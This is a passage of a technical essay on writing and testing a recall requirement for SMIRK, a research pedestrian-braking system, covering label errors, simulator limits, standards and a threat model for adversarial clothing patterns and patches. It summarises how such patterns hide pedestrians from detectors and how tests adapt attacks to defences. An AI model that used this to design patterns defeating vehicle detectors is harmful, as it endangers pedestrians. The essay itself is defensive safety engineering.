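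Some of the successful runs left little margin. In one, the car started at 15 metres a second, and its smallest distance from the pedestrian was 1 metre. At that speed the car covers 1.5 metres between images, so a single missed detection might have caused a collision.

#### Repeats and harmless objects

Borg and colleagues repeated the scenarios with the numerical settings randomly changed by up to 10 percent, and SMIRK again braked every time. Fifty successes in fifty independent encounters would raise the lower bound to 94 percent, but a slightly altered copy of a scenario adds much less information than a new one.

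The SMIRK tests also included 13 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids crossing the road, and SMIRK never braked for them. However, 13 successes are compatible with ghost braking in up to 21 percent of such encounters. Ghost braking has to be very rare in a product, so showing an acceptable rate takes far more driving than showing 99 percent recall.

### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator lets testers stage encounters that would be dangerous or expensive on a road, and repeat them exactly. However, Borg and colleagues point out that their simulated scenes contain only what the team adds and hardly vary, apart from clouds moving across the sky. With the cage, SMIRK had 0.015 percent false positives per image within 80 metres. The scenes included no statues, scarecrows, coats on fences or people on advertising posters, so the figure is of little use for predicting ghost braking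 on real roads.

A pedestrian the radar misses also never reaches the detector, and frame recall on stored images does not count these misses. If the radar found 99.5 percent of pedestrians and the camera system found 99.5 percent of those, the combined recall would be 99.0 percent.

In the simulator, Borg and colleagues gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every basic shape a simple spherical signature. A real child reflects less than an adult, and a metal sign may reflect more than either. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures could have changed the closed-loop results.

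Simulated images can still help find failures. If a detector misses a simulated construction worker, the miss deserves investigation even if the simulation is imperfect. A detection in simulation is weaker evidence, because real scenes contain complications that simulated ones lack. To claim 99 percent recall on real roads, a developer needs real encounters, or at least a comparison showing that the detector misses the same people in recorded scenes and in simulated copies of them.

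### Errors in the labels

SMIRK's testers largely avoided labeling errors because their simulator supplied each pedestrian's position. With real photographs, people have to label the pedestrians by hand or correct labels that software has proposed. If one label in 100 is wrong, the errors are as numerous as all the misses that a 99 percent target allows.

Suppose annotators label 1,000 pedestrians, but ten of the labels are on posters and reflections. A detector that finds all 990 real people and ignores the posters and reflections has a measured recall of 99.0 percent, and missing one real person would put it below the 99 percent target.

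Missing labels push the result the other way. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians are present and the annotators overlook 20 of them, mostly people in shadow. The detector finds 975 of the 980 labelled pedestrians and five of the 20 unlabelled ones. Measured recall is 99.5 percent, but true recall is 98.0 percent, and the five unlabelled pedestrians it found count as false positives. This kind of error is more dangerous because people who are hard for an annotator to notice are often hard for a detector to find too.

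A second person can label a random sample to estimate the labeling error rate, though both labelers may overlook the same pedestrian. Recordings from another sensor, such as lidar, can reveal people who are barely visible in the photograph. Testers should also re-examine the detector's apparent misses and a sample of its apparent hits, because correcting only the labels behind the misses can only raise measured recall.

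Labels must be positioned precisely when pedestrians appear small in the image. With the camera in SMIRK's specification, a child 1.2 metres tall at 80 metres is about 13 pixels high and perhaps 4 wide, so a predicted box of the right size but two pixels too far to the side counts as a miss. SMIRK's data requirements allow a label to be up to 10 percent larger than the tightest possible box. For a box 4 pixels wide, that is less than half a pixel, and human annotators cannot be expected to be that precise.

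IoU can be misleading even when the labels are perfect. In an example from SMIRK, the predicted box for a real pedestrian had an IoU of only 0.3 because the true box extends far below the visible part of the person, probably due to a single pixel.

### Giving dangerous misses more weight

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* argues that testers should concentrate on nearby pedestrians, because missing someone directly in front of the car matters more than missing someone in a distant crowd. It also criticises the most common benchmark subset, called "reasonable", which selects pedestrians by their height in the image and how much of them is visible. This can exclude people in immediate danger.

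The subset usually excludes pedestrians less than 50 pixels tall. In SMIRK's camera, an adult 1.75 metres tall falls below that height beyond about 31 metres. A car travelling at 70 km/h needs 24 metres to stop, so a test on this subset would cover only the last 7 metres before the car has to brake. SMIRK begins looking for a stationary pedestrian at 78 metres, so the test would ignore most of the distance over which SMIRK can detect the person in time.

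The cage lowers SMIRK's recall only within 50 metres, from 99.8 to 96.6 percent. With or without the cage, recall is 99.9 percent between 50 and 80 metres and 92.0 percent beyond 80 metres. The average over all distances falls by only 1.4 points because it includes tens of thousands of distant images that the cage doesn't affect.

A developer could also weight each miss by its likely consequences, for example by the car's speed at impact. But a developer under pressure could choose weights that turn a failure into a pass. It is safer to fix the weights and the slices before the test, and to publish the unweighted counts alongside the weighted result.

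Average precision, the usual summary score for object detectors, is a poor substitute for either kind of recall because it combines precision and recall over many confidence thresholds, while a car operates at only one. With the cage active, SMIRK's average precision for pedestrians at the edge of the image is 0.88, but its recall for them at the operating threshold is 78 percent. A reader who took 0.88 as the detection rate would think the system misses 12 percent of these pedestrians instead of 22 percent.

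### Verification under ISO/PAS 8800

When Borg and colleagues wrote their safety case, ISO was still preparing a document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. ISO published it in December 2024 as ISO/PAS 8800, a "publicly available specification", which can be issued sooner than a full standard. It supplements ISO 26262 and SOTIF with a lifecycle for AI components, and treats data sets as engineering products that need their own requirements, checks and maintenance. Like SOTIF, it leaves the recall figure to the developer.

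For SMIRK, this approach would mean checking whether the data explains the construction worker's result. The project required its images to include every type of pedestrian in the ODD, and the complete collection does. But the team kept each person in a single set, so the training images contain neither a child nor a construction worker. With only eight people, the team had to choose between training on the worker and testing on him. A manufacturer with real recordings could include many workers in both the training and test sets, and could apply the requirement to each set separately.

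Outsiders can rarely check how thoroughly manufacturers do this. Borg and colleagues found their industrial partners very reluctant to be named in anything that might imply liability, and the project largely removed the record of which company contributed what. Comparable counts for a production car seem to be rare. An assessor with access to a manufacturer's files could ask for the number of independent encounters and different people behind each recall figure, the results with every filter active, and the date the team fixed its thresholds and slices.

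## Writing attacks into the requirement

SMIRK's safety case leaves out deliberate attacks, such as the printed jacket, because SOTIF excludes them. For the same reason, Borg and colleagues give security a low priority among the qualities SMIRK needs. The software library that supplied the safety cage's autoencoder also has methods for detecting adversarial inputs, but the project used only its outlier detector.

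That limit is reasonable for a research system that runs only in simulation, but a manufacturer has to address the risk somewhere, and several standards and laws could apply.

### Which standards and laws cover attacks

ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 cover how car manufacturers manage cybersecurity risks, but neither sets a detection rate. Manufacturers who follow ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's cybersecurity engineering standard published in 2021, list what an attacker could harm, work out how an attack could succeed, and rate each possible attack by its impact and feasibility. Feasibility depends on factors such as the time, expertise and equipment the attacker needs. UN Regulation 155 makes similar work a condition of type approval in the EU, Japan and elsewhere. The manufacturer needs an approved cybersecurity management system and must show that it has assessed and treated the risks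 to each type of vehicle.

Both deal mainly with hacking. Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. Its annex of threats mostly concerns networks, software and data, but it includes manipulating what a sensor measures, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. A printed jacket also gives a working sensor a misleading signal, but its wearer never touches the car, so a manufacturer could argue either way about whether it is a cyber threat. But the regulation requires manufacturers to consider relevant risks that the annex doesn't list, so ignoring the jacket would be hard to justify.

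Some safety engineers think SOTIF can cover part of the problem. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) applies SOTIF's model of cause and effect to an adversarial patch near a stop sign. It treats the patch as a "triggering condition" that exposes an existing weakness in the network. The network misses the sign, and the car may fail to stop. On this reading, SOTIF excludes the attacker from the analysis but still covers the weakness. This is more useful for a recall requirement than SMIRK's approach, because a detector that fails on one adversarial pattern may also fail on a harmless pattern that resembles it. However, this approach doesn't show how often the trigger will occur.

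Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) say in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that ISO/PAS 8800 applies when a safety-critical component contains an AI model whose behaviour can create risk. A pedestrian detector clearly qualifies. But in their worked example, robustness means tolerating GPS errors, noisy images and moderate weather, and none of the requirements mentions an attacker, so a developer who copied the example would omit attacks such as the jacket.

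The EU AI Act addresses the problem most directly, in Article 15, which requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. However, Article 15 does not apply directly to the brakes of a type-approved car, because the Act lists vehicle type-approval law in Section B of Annex I, and Article 2(2) limits which parts of the Act apply to products under that section. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112 now apply in full to high-risk systems in these products. Some of those articles require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules for AI safety components, so Article 15 may influence braking systems indirectly.

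ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a guide for the transport sector, lists high-risk obligations that begin on 2 August 2028. This does not necessarily mean that Article 15 becomes binding for pedestrian braking on that date.

A manufacturer therefore has a duty to manage the risk but no agreed test or figure. Experts at a 2022 workshop held by the Commission's Joint Research Centre identified this gap and wanted a certification matrix that covers both adversarial attacks and natural disturbances for each scenario (Kriston, Hamon and colleagues, 2023, *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles*). Without one, the safety team may assume that the security team is handling the jacket, while the security team considers it a detection problem. A single clause that both teams refer to would prevent this.

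### Reflective clothing

Some ordinary clothes can affect a braking system much as an attack would. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that clothing meant to make people easier for drivers to see may make them harder for cars to detect. The researchers moved a dummy in various outfits across a test track. According to Automotive Dive, the cars were a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester.

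The cars approached at 25 mph (40 km/h) with no road lighting, 10 lux on the crosswalk, or 20 lux, the level US federal guidance recommends. According to Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi-vis clothing, IIHS says*, two of the three cars hit the dummy in most of their runs. That result alone does not measure the effect of reflective clothing, because it combines different outfits and light levels, and a car can miss somebody in dark clothes at night too. To isolate the effect, a tester has to compare outfits on the same car in the same light.

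AASHTO Journal's *AAA* describes AAA's tests of the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance workers wear. At night, the clothing's effect ranged from improved avoidance to a complete loss of detection. The same report says that the braking systems avoided 60 percent of night-time impacts in 2025, compared with none in 2019. Average performance can therefore improve greatly while a system still fails to detect a particular group.

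Nobody in these tests was trying to deceive a car. A requirement that excludes "clothing that deceives the detector" would still exclude many road workers, who wear such clothing because their employers or the law require it. Intent is also a poor criterion because testers cannot see it in an image. A better requirement would count all ordinary clothing towards the 99 percent target, with a separate score for reflective workwear, and reserve the attack clause for things designed or altered to cause errors.

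An attack may also need little expertise, since anyone can buy a reflective vest. Testers would be unlikely to find a weakness to reflective clothing by asking what confuses a human driver. According to Kriston and colleagues, experts at the Joint Research Centre's workshop concluded that the difficult cases for an automated vehicle can be very different from those for a person.

### A threat model for pedestrian braking

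A threat model describes what an attacker can change, know and reach. It should begin with the attacker's aim, because making a car fail to detect a pedestrian and making it brake when nothing is there require different defences. A recall clause covers only missed detections, so attacks that cause false braking belong under the limit on false detections.

Few people are likely to knowingly wear a jacket printed with an adversarial pattern, because they would be risking their own lives. But an attacker could sell or give the jackets to people who don't know what the pattern does, or put up a patterned board where people cross. A developer who excludes these attacks because nobody would endanger themselves overlooks attackers who endanger others.

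The table suggests how a system like SMIRK could divide up the possible attacks:

| What the attacker alters | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing or carried objects | Printed jacket or umbrella | Recall clause |
| Roadside objects | Patterned board behind the pedestrian | Recall clause, with limits on size and position |
| Light | Projected pattern, or laser aimed at the camera | Separate clause, especially if the ODD includes darkness |
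| Radar signals | Jamming | Separate clause, because the camera search may never start |
| The camera | Sticker on the lens | Checks of the camera's condition |
| Software or training data | Replaced detector network | Cybersecurity process under Regulation 155 |

Each excluded attack needs a reason and somebody responsible for the risk. SMIRK's developers could exclude most projected patterns because the ODD requires daylight, when projectors have little effect. That reason would no longer hold if they extended the ODD to night driving. Being unable to defend against an attack is a reason to reconsider the system and does not justify excluding the attack.

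The threat model can also exclude changes that would hide the person from an attentive driver, such as standing behind a board. This rule keeps the clause focused on failures specific to the detector. It works less well at night, when drivers miss many people the car is supposed to find.

#### How the sensors combine

In SMIRK, the radar, the detector, the out-of-distribution check and the rule engine must all agree before the car brakes. This makes ghost braking harder to cause, because an attacker has to get past all four. A projected pedestrian, for instance, gives no radar echo, so it can't trigger the brakes unless there is also a real object on a collision course. But requiring agreement also gives an attacker more ways to cause a miss, because defeating any one of the four is enough.

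Abrecht and colleagues mention sensor fusion, which combines several sensors, as one defence against adversarial inputs. With two sensors, fusion helps against misses if either can start the brakes, because the attacker must then deceive both, but not if either can prevent braking, as in SMIRK. The threat model should specify which arrangement it assumes.

#### What the attacker knows

SMIRK's network, training images and thresholds are public, so the threat model has to assume that an attacker knows them. A manufacturer keeps its network secret, but an attacker can still buy the car and observe when it brakes, or extract the software. Assuming full knowledge is safer because the requirement then remains valid if the network leaks, but it makes the target harder to meet. A developer who assumes less should explain who will watch for leaks.

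The requirement should also specify an attacker who knows about the defences. A pattern designed to fool only YOLOv5 may fail because the safety cage responds to it unexpectedly, but an attacker who knows about the cage can design a pattern to fool both.

#### Distance and speed

A printed pattern can affect the detector only through the pixels it occupies. At 78 metres, where the search for a stationary pedestrian begins when the car is travelling at 70 km/h, a panel 40 cm wide and 50 cm high occupies about 5 by 6 pixels in SMIRK's camera image, too few to show fine details. Because SMIRK brakes on the first accepted detection, a pattern that works only at close range would take effect too late to prevent braking.

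At 30 km/h, the search begins at 33 metres, where the panel occupies about 11 by 13 pixels. The panel is more than 80 pixels wide by the time the car must brake, about 4 metres from the pedestrian. A printed pattern therefore has a better chance at low speed, although the resulting collision is less likely to kill. A pedestrian who steps out suddenly also gives the detector only close-range images. The threat model should list the speeds, distances and kinds of encounter it covers, because success against close-up photographs is weak evidence of success against the first image at 78 metres.

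### Five ways to word the requirement

#### Exclude attacks from the ODD

A developer can state that the ODD includes only pedestrians and surroundings that nobody has altered to deceive the system. This is honest if the developer has no evidence about attacks, and it means the recall measured in ordinary tests remains valid. It also matches the division between SOTIF and the cybersecurity standards.

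Excluding adversarial attacks from the operational design domain (ODD) changes which misses count against the recall target but doesn't prevent any of them. An ODD is supposed to describe conditions that the developer can recognise, and the car cannot detect that a jacket printed with an adversarial pattern has taken it outside its domain. The exclusion is defensible only if the manufacturer's cybersecurity assessment covers the same attacks.

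#### Demand 99 percent under every attack in the threat model

This wording protects pedestrians the most and needs no estimate of how common attacks are. It suits a narrow threat model, such as a few known patterns on clothing. If the threat model is broad, developers may find the target unattainable and narrow the model until the detector passes.

The wording is also ambiguous. Suppose testers have ten patterns, each of which hides a different 1 percent of pedestrians. The detector has 99 percent recall against each pattern, so it passes if the attacker must use one pattern for everybody. If the attacker can choose the best pattern for each person, it misses 10 percent of pedestrians and fails with a recall of 90 percent. In symbols, let D(e, a) be 1 if the system detects the pedestrian in encounter e under attack a, and 0 otherwise. The two readings are:

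- one pattern for everyone: the minimum over a of the average of D(e, a) over e;
- a pattern for each person: the average over e of the minimum of D(e, a) over a.

The second value can never exceed the first. The appropriate value depends on the attacker. Somebody who sells jackets has to use a pattern that works on many people, whereas somebody targeting a particular person can design a pattern for that person.

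Testing also can't show that the claim holds for "every attack", because testers can try only a limited number of patterns. A mathematical proof can cover every attack in a set, but so far only for restricted sets.

#### Set a separate, lower adversarial target

The developer could require 99 percent recall for ordinary encounters and, say, 80 percent for those under attack. The ordinary target remains strict, and a reader can see how much protection the attack removes. The developer can raise the lower target as defences improve.

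The lower recall target for attacks is hard to justify. Deriving the ordinary target from an acceptable rate of harm requires knowing how often dangerous encounters occur, and nobody knows this for attacks. An adversarial target is therefore better understood as a measure of how hard the system is to defeat than as a figure calculated from risk.

The target must also apply to the most effective pattern. If eight of ten patterns never work and two always do, average recall is 80 percent. An attacker would choose one of the two that work, and recall would then be zero.

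#### Average over attacked and ordinary encounters

A single average gives the developer one figure to meet. If f is the share of encounters that involve an attack, overall recall is

(1 − f) × ordinary recall + f × adversarial recall.

With an ordinary recall of 99.5 percent and an adversarial recall of 50 percent, overall recall is 99.5 − 49.5f percent, where f is the fraction of encounters that involve an attack. The system could therefore miss half of all attacked pedestrians and still meet the 99 percent requirement, as long as f is no more than 0.5 / 49.5, or about 1 percent of encounters.

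| Adversarial recall | Largest share of attacked encounters that still meets 99 percent |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 5.3 percent |
| 50 percent | 1.0 percent |
| 0 percent | 0.5 percent |

If ordinary recall is 99.5 percent and fewer than one encounter in 200 involves an attack, a detector that misses every attacked pedestrian still meets the 99 percent target. The developer can also compensate for attacks by improving recall on easy cases. If adversarial recall stays at 50 percent, raising ordinary recall from 99.5 to 99.9 percent increases the share of encounters that can involve an attack from 1.0 to 1.8 percent.

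An average makes more sense for reflective workwear than for attacks. A developer can count how many people wear reflective workwear on the roads where the car will drive, and that number doesn't depend on the detector. An attacker chooses a pattern because it fools the detector, so the frequency of attacks depends on the weakness that the requirement is supposed to limit.

The frequency of attacks can also change suddenly. If a manufacturer had records of a million encounters without an attack, and attacks occurred independently at a constant rate, it could conclude with 95 percent confidence that they affect no more than about three encounters in a million. But that estimate would no longer be reliable once somebody published a working pattern, because every car with the same network would become vulnerable at once. Attacks could also be concentrated at a single crossing, where they would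 endanger many people while barely affecting the national average.

ISO/SAE 21434 rates attacks by feasibility, so there is no need to predict how often they will happen. A pattern that anyone can download and print deserves more attention than one that requires a laboratory, even if neither has appeared on a road. But a feasibility rating doesn't determine how much weight an attack should have in average recall.

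#### Require a safe vehicle outcome

The developer could instead require that the car avoid the pedestrian, or hit them below a stated speed, under every attack in the threat model. This requirement comes closest to what matters for the pedestrian. It also leaves engineers free to use another sensor, warn the driver or brake earlier instead of making one network resist every adversarial pattern.

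However, an outcome requirement gives the people who train the detector no target of their own. It is also expensive to test, because each result needs a full approach in a simulator or on a track. And a car could pass because its radar triggers the brakes whenever anything is ahead, which would protect pedestrians in printed jackets but cause a lot of unnecessary braking. The requirement therefore needs a limit on unnecessary braking and a supporting target for the detector.

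#### Attacks in the York table

Shahbeigi and colleagues include "malicious attacks" in their table of camera noise factors, with two states, false and true. Half of the 24 combinations in that group involve an attack. A developer can use the table to express three of the wordings above by excluding the attacked rows, giving them the same target as the others, or giving them a lower one. Each row has its own requirement, so the method avoids the single average.

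"True" is too vague to test, however, because it could mean anything from a faint laser to a fully covered lens. The table gives lens scratches three levels, and attacks need at least as much detail. Replacing "true" with four defined kinds of attack would increase the group from 24 to 60 combinations.

The table also covers only the camera, so it omits radar jamming. A printed jacket is not really a camera noise factor, because a camera that takes a sharp picture of it is working correctly. The jacket belongs in the description of pedestrians or in a separate threat model. No row combines an attack with low light, although an attacker could wait until dark.

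### When rejecting strange inputs causes a miss

Rejecting unusual images keeps SMIRK from braking for a misidentified traffic cone, but it doesn't protect a pedestrian in strange clothing. The problem is worse because the cage never reconsiders an object it has rejected. Borg and colleagues adopted this rule because the ODD allows only one object in each scene, so the system can't confuse a rejected object with a new one. Since SMIRK also brakes on the first accepted detection, its response to an object depends entirely on whether the cage accepts or rejects the first detection.

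Suppose the cage wrongly rejects a certain pedestrian in one image out of ten, and that its errors are independent. Under the present rule, SMIRK would fail to brake in 10 percent of encounters with that person, even if it had 26 more images to use. If it judged each image separately, it would almost never miss them, but a cone would also have more chances to cause ghost braking. If the cage wrongly accepts a misidentified cone in one image out of 100, the chance of ghost braking is 1 percent under the present rule and 24 percent if 27 images are judged separately.

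A majority vote over the first three images would do better on both counts in this example:

| Rule | Pedestrian missed | Braking for the cone |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement is final | 10 percent | 1 percent |
| Each of 27 images judged afresh | Practically never | 24 percent |
| Majority of the first three images | 2.8 percent | 0.03 percent |

The vote needs one or two extra images, which take up to 0.2 seconds. The cage's errors probably come in clusters, which would make the vote less helpful, and it would not help at all against clothing that the cage rejects every time.

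SMIRK's cage rejected the construction worker in about 9 percent of images within 50 metres, so the problem can occur without an attacker. At speeds below 45 km/h, SMIRK begins its search for a stationary pedestrian within that distance. If the first image is as likely to be rejected as the others, SMIRK would ignore the worker in roughly one encounter in eleven. Somebody who wanted to exploit this wouldn't need to analyse the network, because unusual clothing might be enough.

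A recall requirement should count a rejected pedestrian as a miss. Otherwise, a developer could report high adversarial recall by treating every rejection as a successful defence. The requirement should also specify what the car does after a rejection, because the attacker wants the car to take no action.

### A sample clause

For a system like SMIRK, the most workable combination is a separate target for the most effective pattern and a required vehicle response when the cage rejects a possible pedestrian. The clause below is an example, and its 90 percent target is a placeholder that a developer would have to justify.

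| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker may alter the pedestrian's clothing and carried objects with printed patterns that emit no light. An attentive driver could still recognise the person at 50 metres. The attacker knows the network, thresholds and safety cage, and may choose a different pattern for each type of pedestrian. The cybersecurity assessment covers roadside objects, projected light, radar interference and access to the car. |
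| Metric | Encounter recall of the complete system within the ODD. An encounter counts as a success only if the system accepts the detection early enough for full braking to stop the car. Rejections count as misses. |
| Target | At least 99 percent in ordinary encounters, with a separate score for reflective workwear. At least 90 percent for each type of pedestrian wearing the most effective pattern that testers find for that type. No averaging of the two targets. |
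| Confidence | 95 percent for each target, using encounters that played no part in training the system or designing the patterns. |
| Fallback | If the radar reports an object on a collision course and the detector reports a pedestrian, but the safety cage rejects the detection, the car warns the driver and brakes at 2.4 metres per second squared. It continues to check new images and brakes fully if it accepts one. |

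To show with 95 percent confidence that it meets the 90 percent target, the system needs 29 independent encounters without a miss, or 46 with at most one, for each type of pedestrian and the pattern chosen for it. Testers should select the pattern in one set of encounters and measure recall in another, so that chance misses during selection don't distort the result. The confidence level doesn't cover patterns that nobody has tried, so the test report should state how long the testers searched for patterns and which methods they used.

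The clause specifies encounters because a percentage without a unit can make a large contradiction hard to notice. In a worked example by Abbaspour and colleagues, a system that checks whether a car is inside its ODD must achieve at least 99 percent correct classifications and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. At the required five checks a second, ten hours contain 180,000 checks, and 99 percent accuracy would permit 1,800 errors, so the two limits can't both describe individual checks.

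That example also includes a fallback. If the system's confidence drops below 0.80, it must alert the driver and begin to slow the car within 100 milliseconds. Low confidence is a useful trigger when a sensor deteriorates, but a successful attack can make a pedestrian detector produce no detections at all. The sample clause has the same limitation, because its fallback protects people whose detections the cage rejects but not people the detector misses. Braking for every radar object without a matching detection would protect them too, but would cause much more ghost braking.

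The fallback brakes gently, at 2.4 metres per second squared, because a rejected object may well be harmless. This deceleration is just below the 0.25 g of added braking that fails a car in the US false-activation tests. A car that starts braking at this rate 4 seconds before impact can stop for a stationary pedestrian from about 69 km/h, or 64 km/h if the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond. But if a child appears 1.2 seconds before impact at 50 km/h, gentle braking reduces the impact speed only to about 38 km/h. SMIRK would need a new brake controller for this fallback, since the present version can brake only at full power.

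The threat model needs a version number and a review date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners and researchers in automotive perception and found that safety evidence can fall behind when requirements such as cybersecurity change. For this clause, a newly published adversarial pattern, a leaked network or a software update that changes the detector should each trigger a new test before the scheduled review.

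## Testing whether the requirement holds under attack

The sample clause requires 90 percent encounter recall against the most effective pattern that testers can find. Tests can show that a system fails this requirement much more easily than they can show that it meets it. If a printed jacket hides 30 of 100 pedestrians from the system, adversarial recall is at most about 70 percent, however well the system does against other jackets. If the jacket hides nobody, the testers have learned only that this jacket doesn't work, and somebody with more time or a better method may still produce one that does.

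Ordinary testing is more informative because a long run without misses supports a claim about further encounters of the same kind. Attackers don't pick patterns at random, so a hundred failed patterns are weak evidence about the next one. Only a mathematical proof, called a certificate, gives a lower bound. For a given threat model and set of pedestrians:

certified recall ≤ adversarial recall ≤ recall under the strongest attack found

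The true recall under attack lies between a lower bound, which a better proof raises, and an upper bound, which a better attack lowers.

### Three steps, from stored images to a moving car

Stored images are the cheapest place to look for weaknesses, so testers should start there and print only the patterns that look dangerous.

| Step | What the testers do | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Insert patterns into stored images, adapting them to the detector and safety cage together | Software version and thresholds, what the attacker knows, number of patterns tried, time spent, recall by pedestrian type and distance, and whether the detector or the cage caused each miss |
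| Physical or simulated objects | Put the strongest patterns on a mannequin or simulated person, and vary distance, angle and light | Distance at the first accepted detection, longest run of misses, and the same measurements for plain and randomly patterned clothing |
| Closed loop | Let the detections operate the brakes | When braking starts, impact speed, ghost braking, and the result of every run, including those in which the attack failed |

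#### Digital attacks adapted to the defence

A defence can look good because the testers used patterns it was built to stop. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences on photographs of stop signs with digitally added patches. A filter that smooths out sharp detail reduced a standard attack's success rate from 73 to 52 percent of images. A patch with a smooth texture succeeded in 38 percent of images without the filter and 41 percent with it. Testers who tried only the standard attack would have reported an improvement and missed that the filter did not help against the smooth patch.

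Wu and colleagues' defence, AdROD, generates ten slightly different detectors for each image and combines their results, which makes it hard to tailor a pattern to any one detector. An attack designed without knowledge of AdROD succeeded on 19.5 percent of the stop-sign images. Attackers who knew how AdROD worked, but not the random numbers it was using at the time, raised this to at most 25.7 percent. The small increase counts in AdROD's favour, but Wu and colleagues tested such informed attacks only on stop signs.

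For people, they added patches to 426 photographs and didn't adapt the attacks to AdROD:

| Patch on a person | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AdROD |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangular | 68.5 percent | 17.2 percent |
| Square | 58.7 percent | 8.8 percent |

An attack counts as a success here if the detector misses the person, gives the wrong label or places the box badly. AdROD therefore correctly handled 83 percent of the people with the rectangular patch and 91 percent of those with the square one. These figures are upper bounds on its adversarial recall, and the 83 percent figure is already below a 90 percent target.

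Wu and colleagues also tried a detector trained on patched stop signs. The rectangular patch still hid people from it in 67.6 percent of images, and the square patch succeeded slightly more often than it did against a detector with no defence. So good results on stop signs are a poor substitute for testing on pedestrians.

#### Distance, angle and a fair comparison

*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used the CARLA driving simulator to compare published attacks under identical conditions. It tested 13 attacks on people against 48 detectors, in ten kinds of weather, at five distances and from 16 viewing angles, and measured the proportion of ordinary recall that each attack removed. Most attacks on people removed less than 20 percent, while some attacks on vehicles removed more than 70 percent.

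A success rate of 20 percent would still cut a detector's recall from 99 to 79 percent. The figures are also averages over all conditions, and an attacker can choose the place and the weather. Lian and colleagues suggest that the attacks did worse than originally reported partly because the detectors were newer and more robust than the ones the attacks were made for. The low scores therefore show that old patterns transfer poorly to new detectors and different conditions, but not how well the same detectors would resist patterns made for them.

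Lian and colleagues also tested clean objects and objects covered in random noise. Without such a comparison, testers can count misses that would have happened anyway as the pattern's effect. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed full-size stop signs and filmed them from distances of 45 metres down to 4. One attack on YOLOv2, an early relative of SMIRK's detector, had an average success rate of 71 percent over nine distance ranges. But YOLOv2 found no signs beyond 20 metres, so their results for the unaltered sign give an average miss rate of 66 percent over the same ranges, and the pattern added only about 5 percentage points.

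A pattern's effect can also change sharply with distance, which an average over all distances would not show. Wu and colleagues drove a camera towards a printed patch on a stop sign, starting 20 metres away. The patch had no effect on an undefended detector until the camera was 12 metres away. It hid the sign in 78 percent of images between 12 and 8 metres, in all images between 8 and 4 metres, and in 46 percent of images closer than that. A car that brakes on the first detection would have found this sign at 20 metres and could easily have stopped from 40 km/h, which takes about 8 metres.

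### How a late detection becomes a collision

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at NIST, the US standards institute, judge a detector by whether it recognises a stop sign while the car still has room to stop. They mostly studied weather and obstructed views, but the criterion also suits pedestrian detection under attack. In their example, a car travelling at 30 mph with a reaction time of one second needs 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. An adversarial pattern that delays detection until the car is 30 metres away would therefore leave enough room to stop on the dry road but cause a collision on the wet one.

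For a car travelling at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, or 19.44 metres a second, and braking at 8 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 24 metres. If the system first detects a stationary pedestrian at 20 metres, the car hits them at

√(19.44² − 2 × 8 × 20) = 7.6 metres a second,

or about 27 km/h. The table gives the same calculation for other distances and for a wet road on which the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared:

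| First accepted detection | Impact speed, dry road | Impact speed, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | Car stops | Car stops |
| 30 m | Car stops | 32 km/h |
| 20 m | 27 km/h | 48 km/h |
| 10 m | 53 km/h | 60 km/h |

These figures assume that the brakes act at once. If they take 0.3 seconds to build up pressure, the car travels nearly 6 metres in that time, and the impact speed for detection at 20 metres on a dry road rises from 27 to 44 km/h.

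The timing of the misses can matter more than their number. Suppose testers film an approach from 78 metres at a steady 70 km/h, which gives about 40 images. One pattern hides the pedestrian in every image except the first, so frame recall is 2.5 percent, but SMIRK brakes on that first image and stops in time. Another hides the pedestrian only until the car is 20 metres away. Frame recall is then about 25 percent, but the car hits the pedestrian at 27 km/h.

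### Closed-loop results

Wang and colleagues tested whether attacks that hide a stop sign from a detector also make a car drive past it. They fed the detection rates from their films into a driving simulator with a complete control system, including a tracker that drops an object only after the detector misses it several times in a row. The car approached the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), with ten runs for each attack at each speed.

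None of the earlier attacks made the car run the stop sign, even though some hid it from the detector in more than half of the images. In one case, the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and the detector still found the sign in 90 percent of images taken between 15 and 20 metres away. Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the whole vehicle, focusing on the distances at which detection determines whether it stops in time. The redesigned attacks made the car run the sign in an average of about 70 percent of tests.

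The absence of violations under the earlier attacks is weaker evidence than it appears, because ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26 percent. The simulator also dropped detections at random and independently in each image. At a detection rate of 90 percent, the chance of missing all six images in a given sequence would then be about one in a million. Real misses tend to cluster, so they could break the tracker's record far more often.

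The result also depended on how hard the car braked. In a test at 35 mph, one of the earlier attacks caused no violations when the car could brake at 6 metres per second squared, but at 3.4 metres per second squared it caused violations in 20 percent of runs with one tracker and 50 percent with another. A car that brakes more gently has to start braking earlier, when the sign is farther away and easier to hide.

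#### Pedestrians in a patterned shirt

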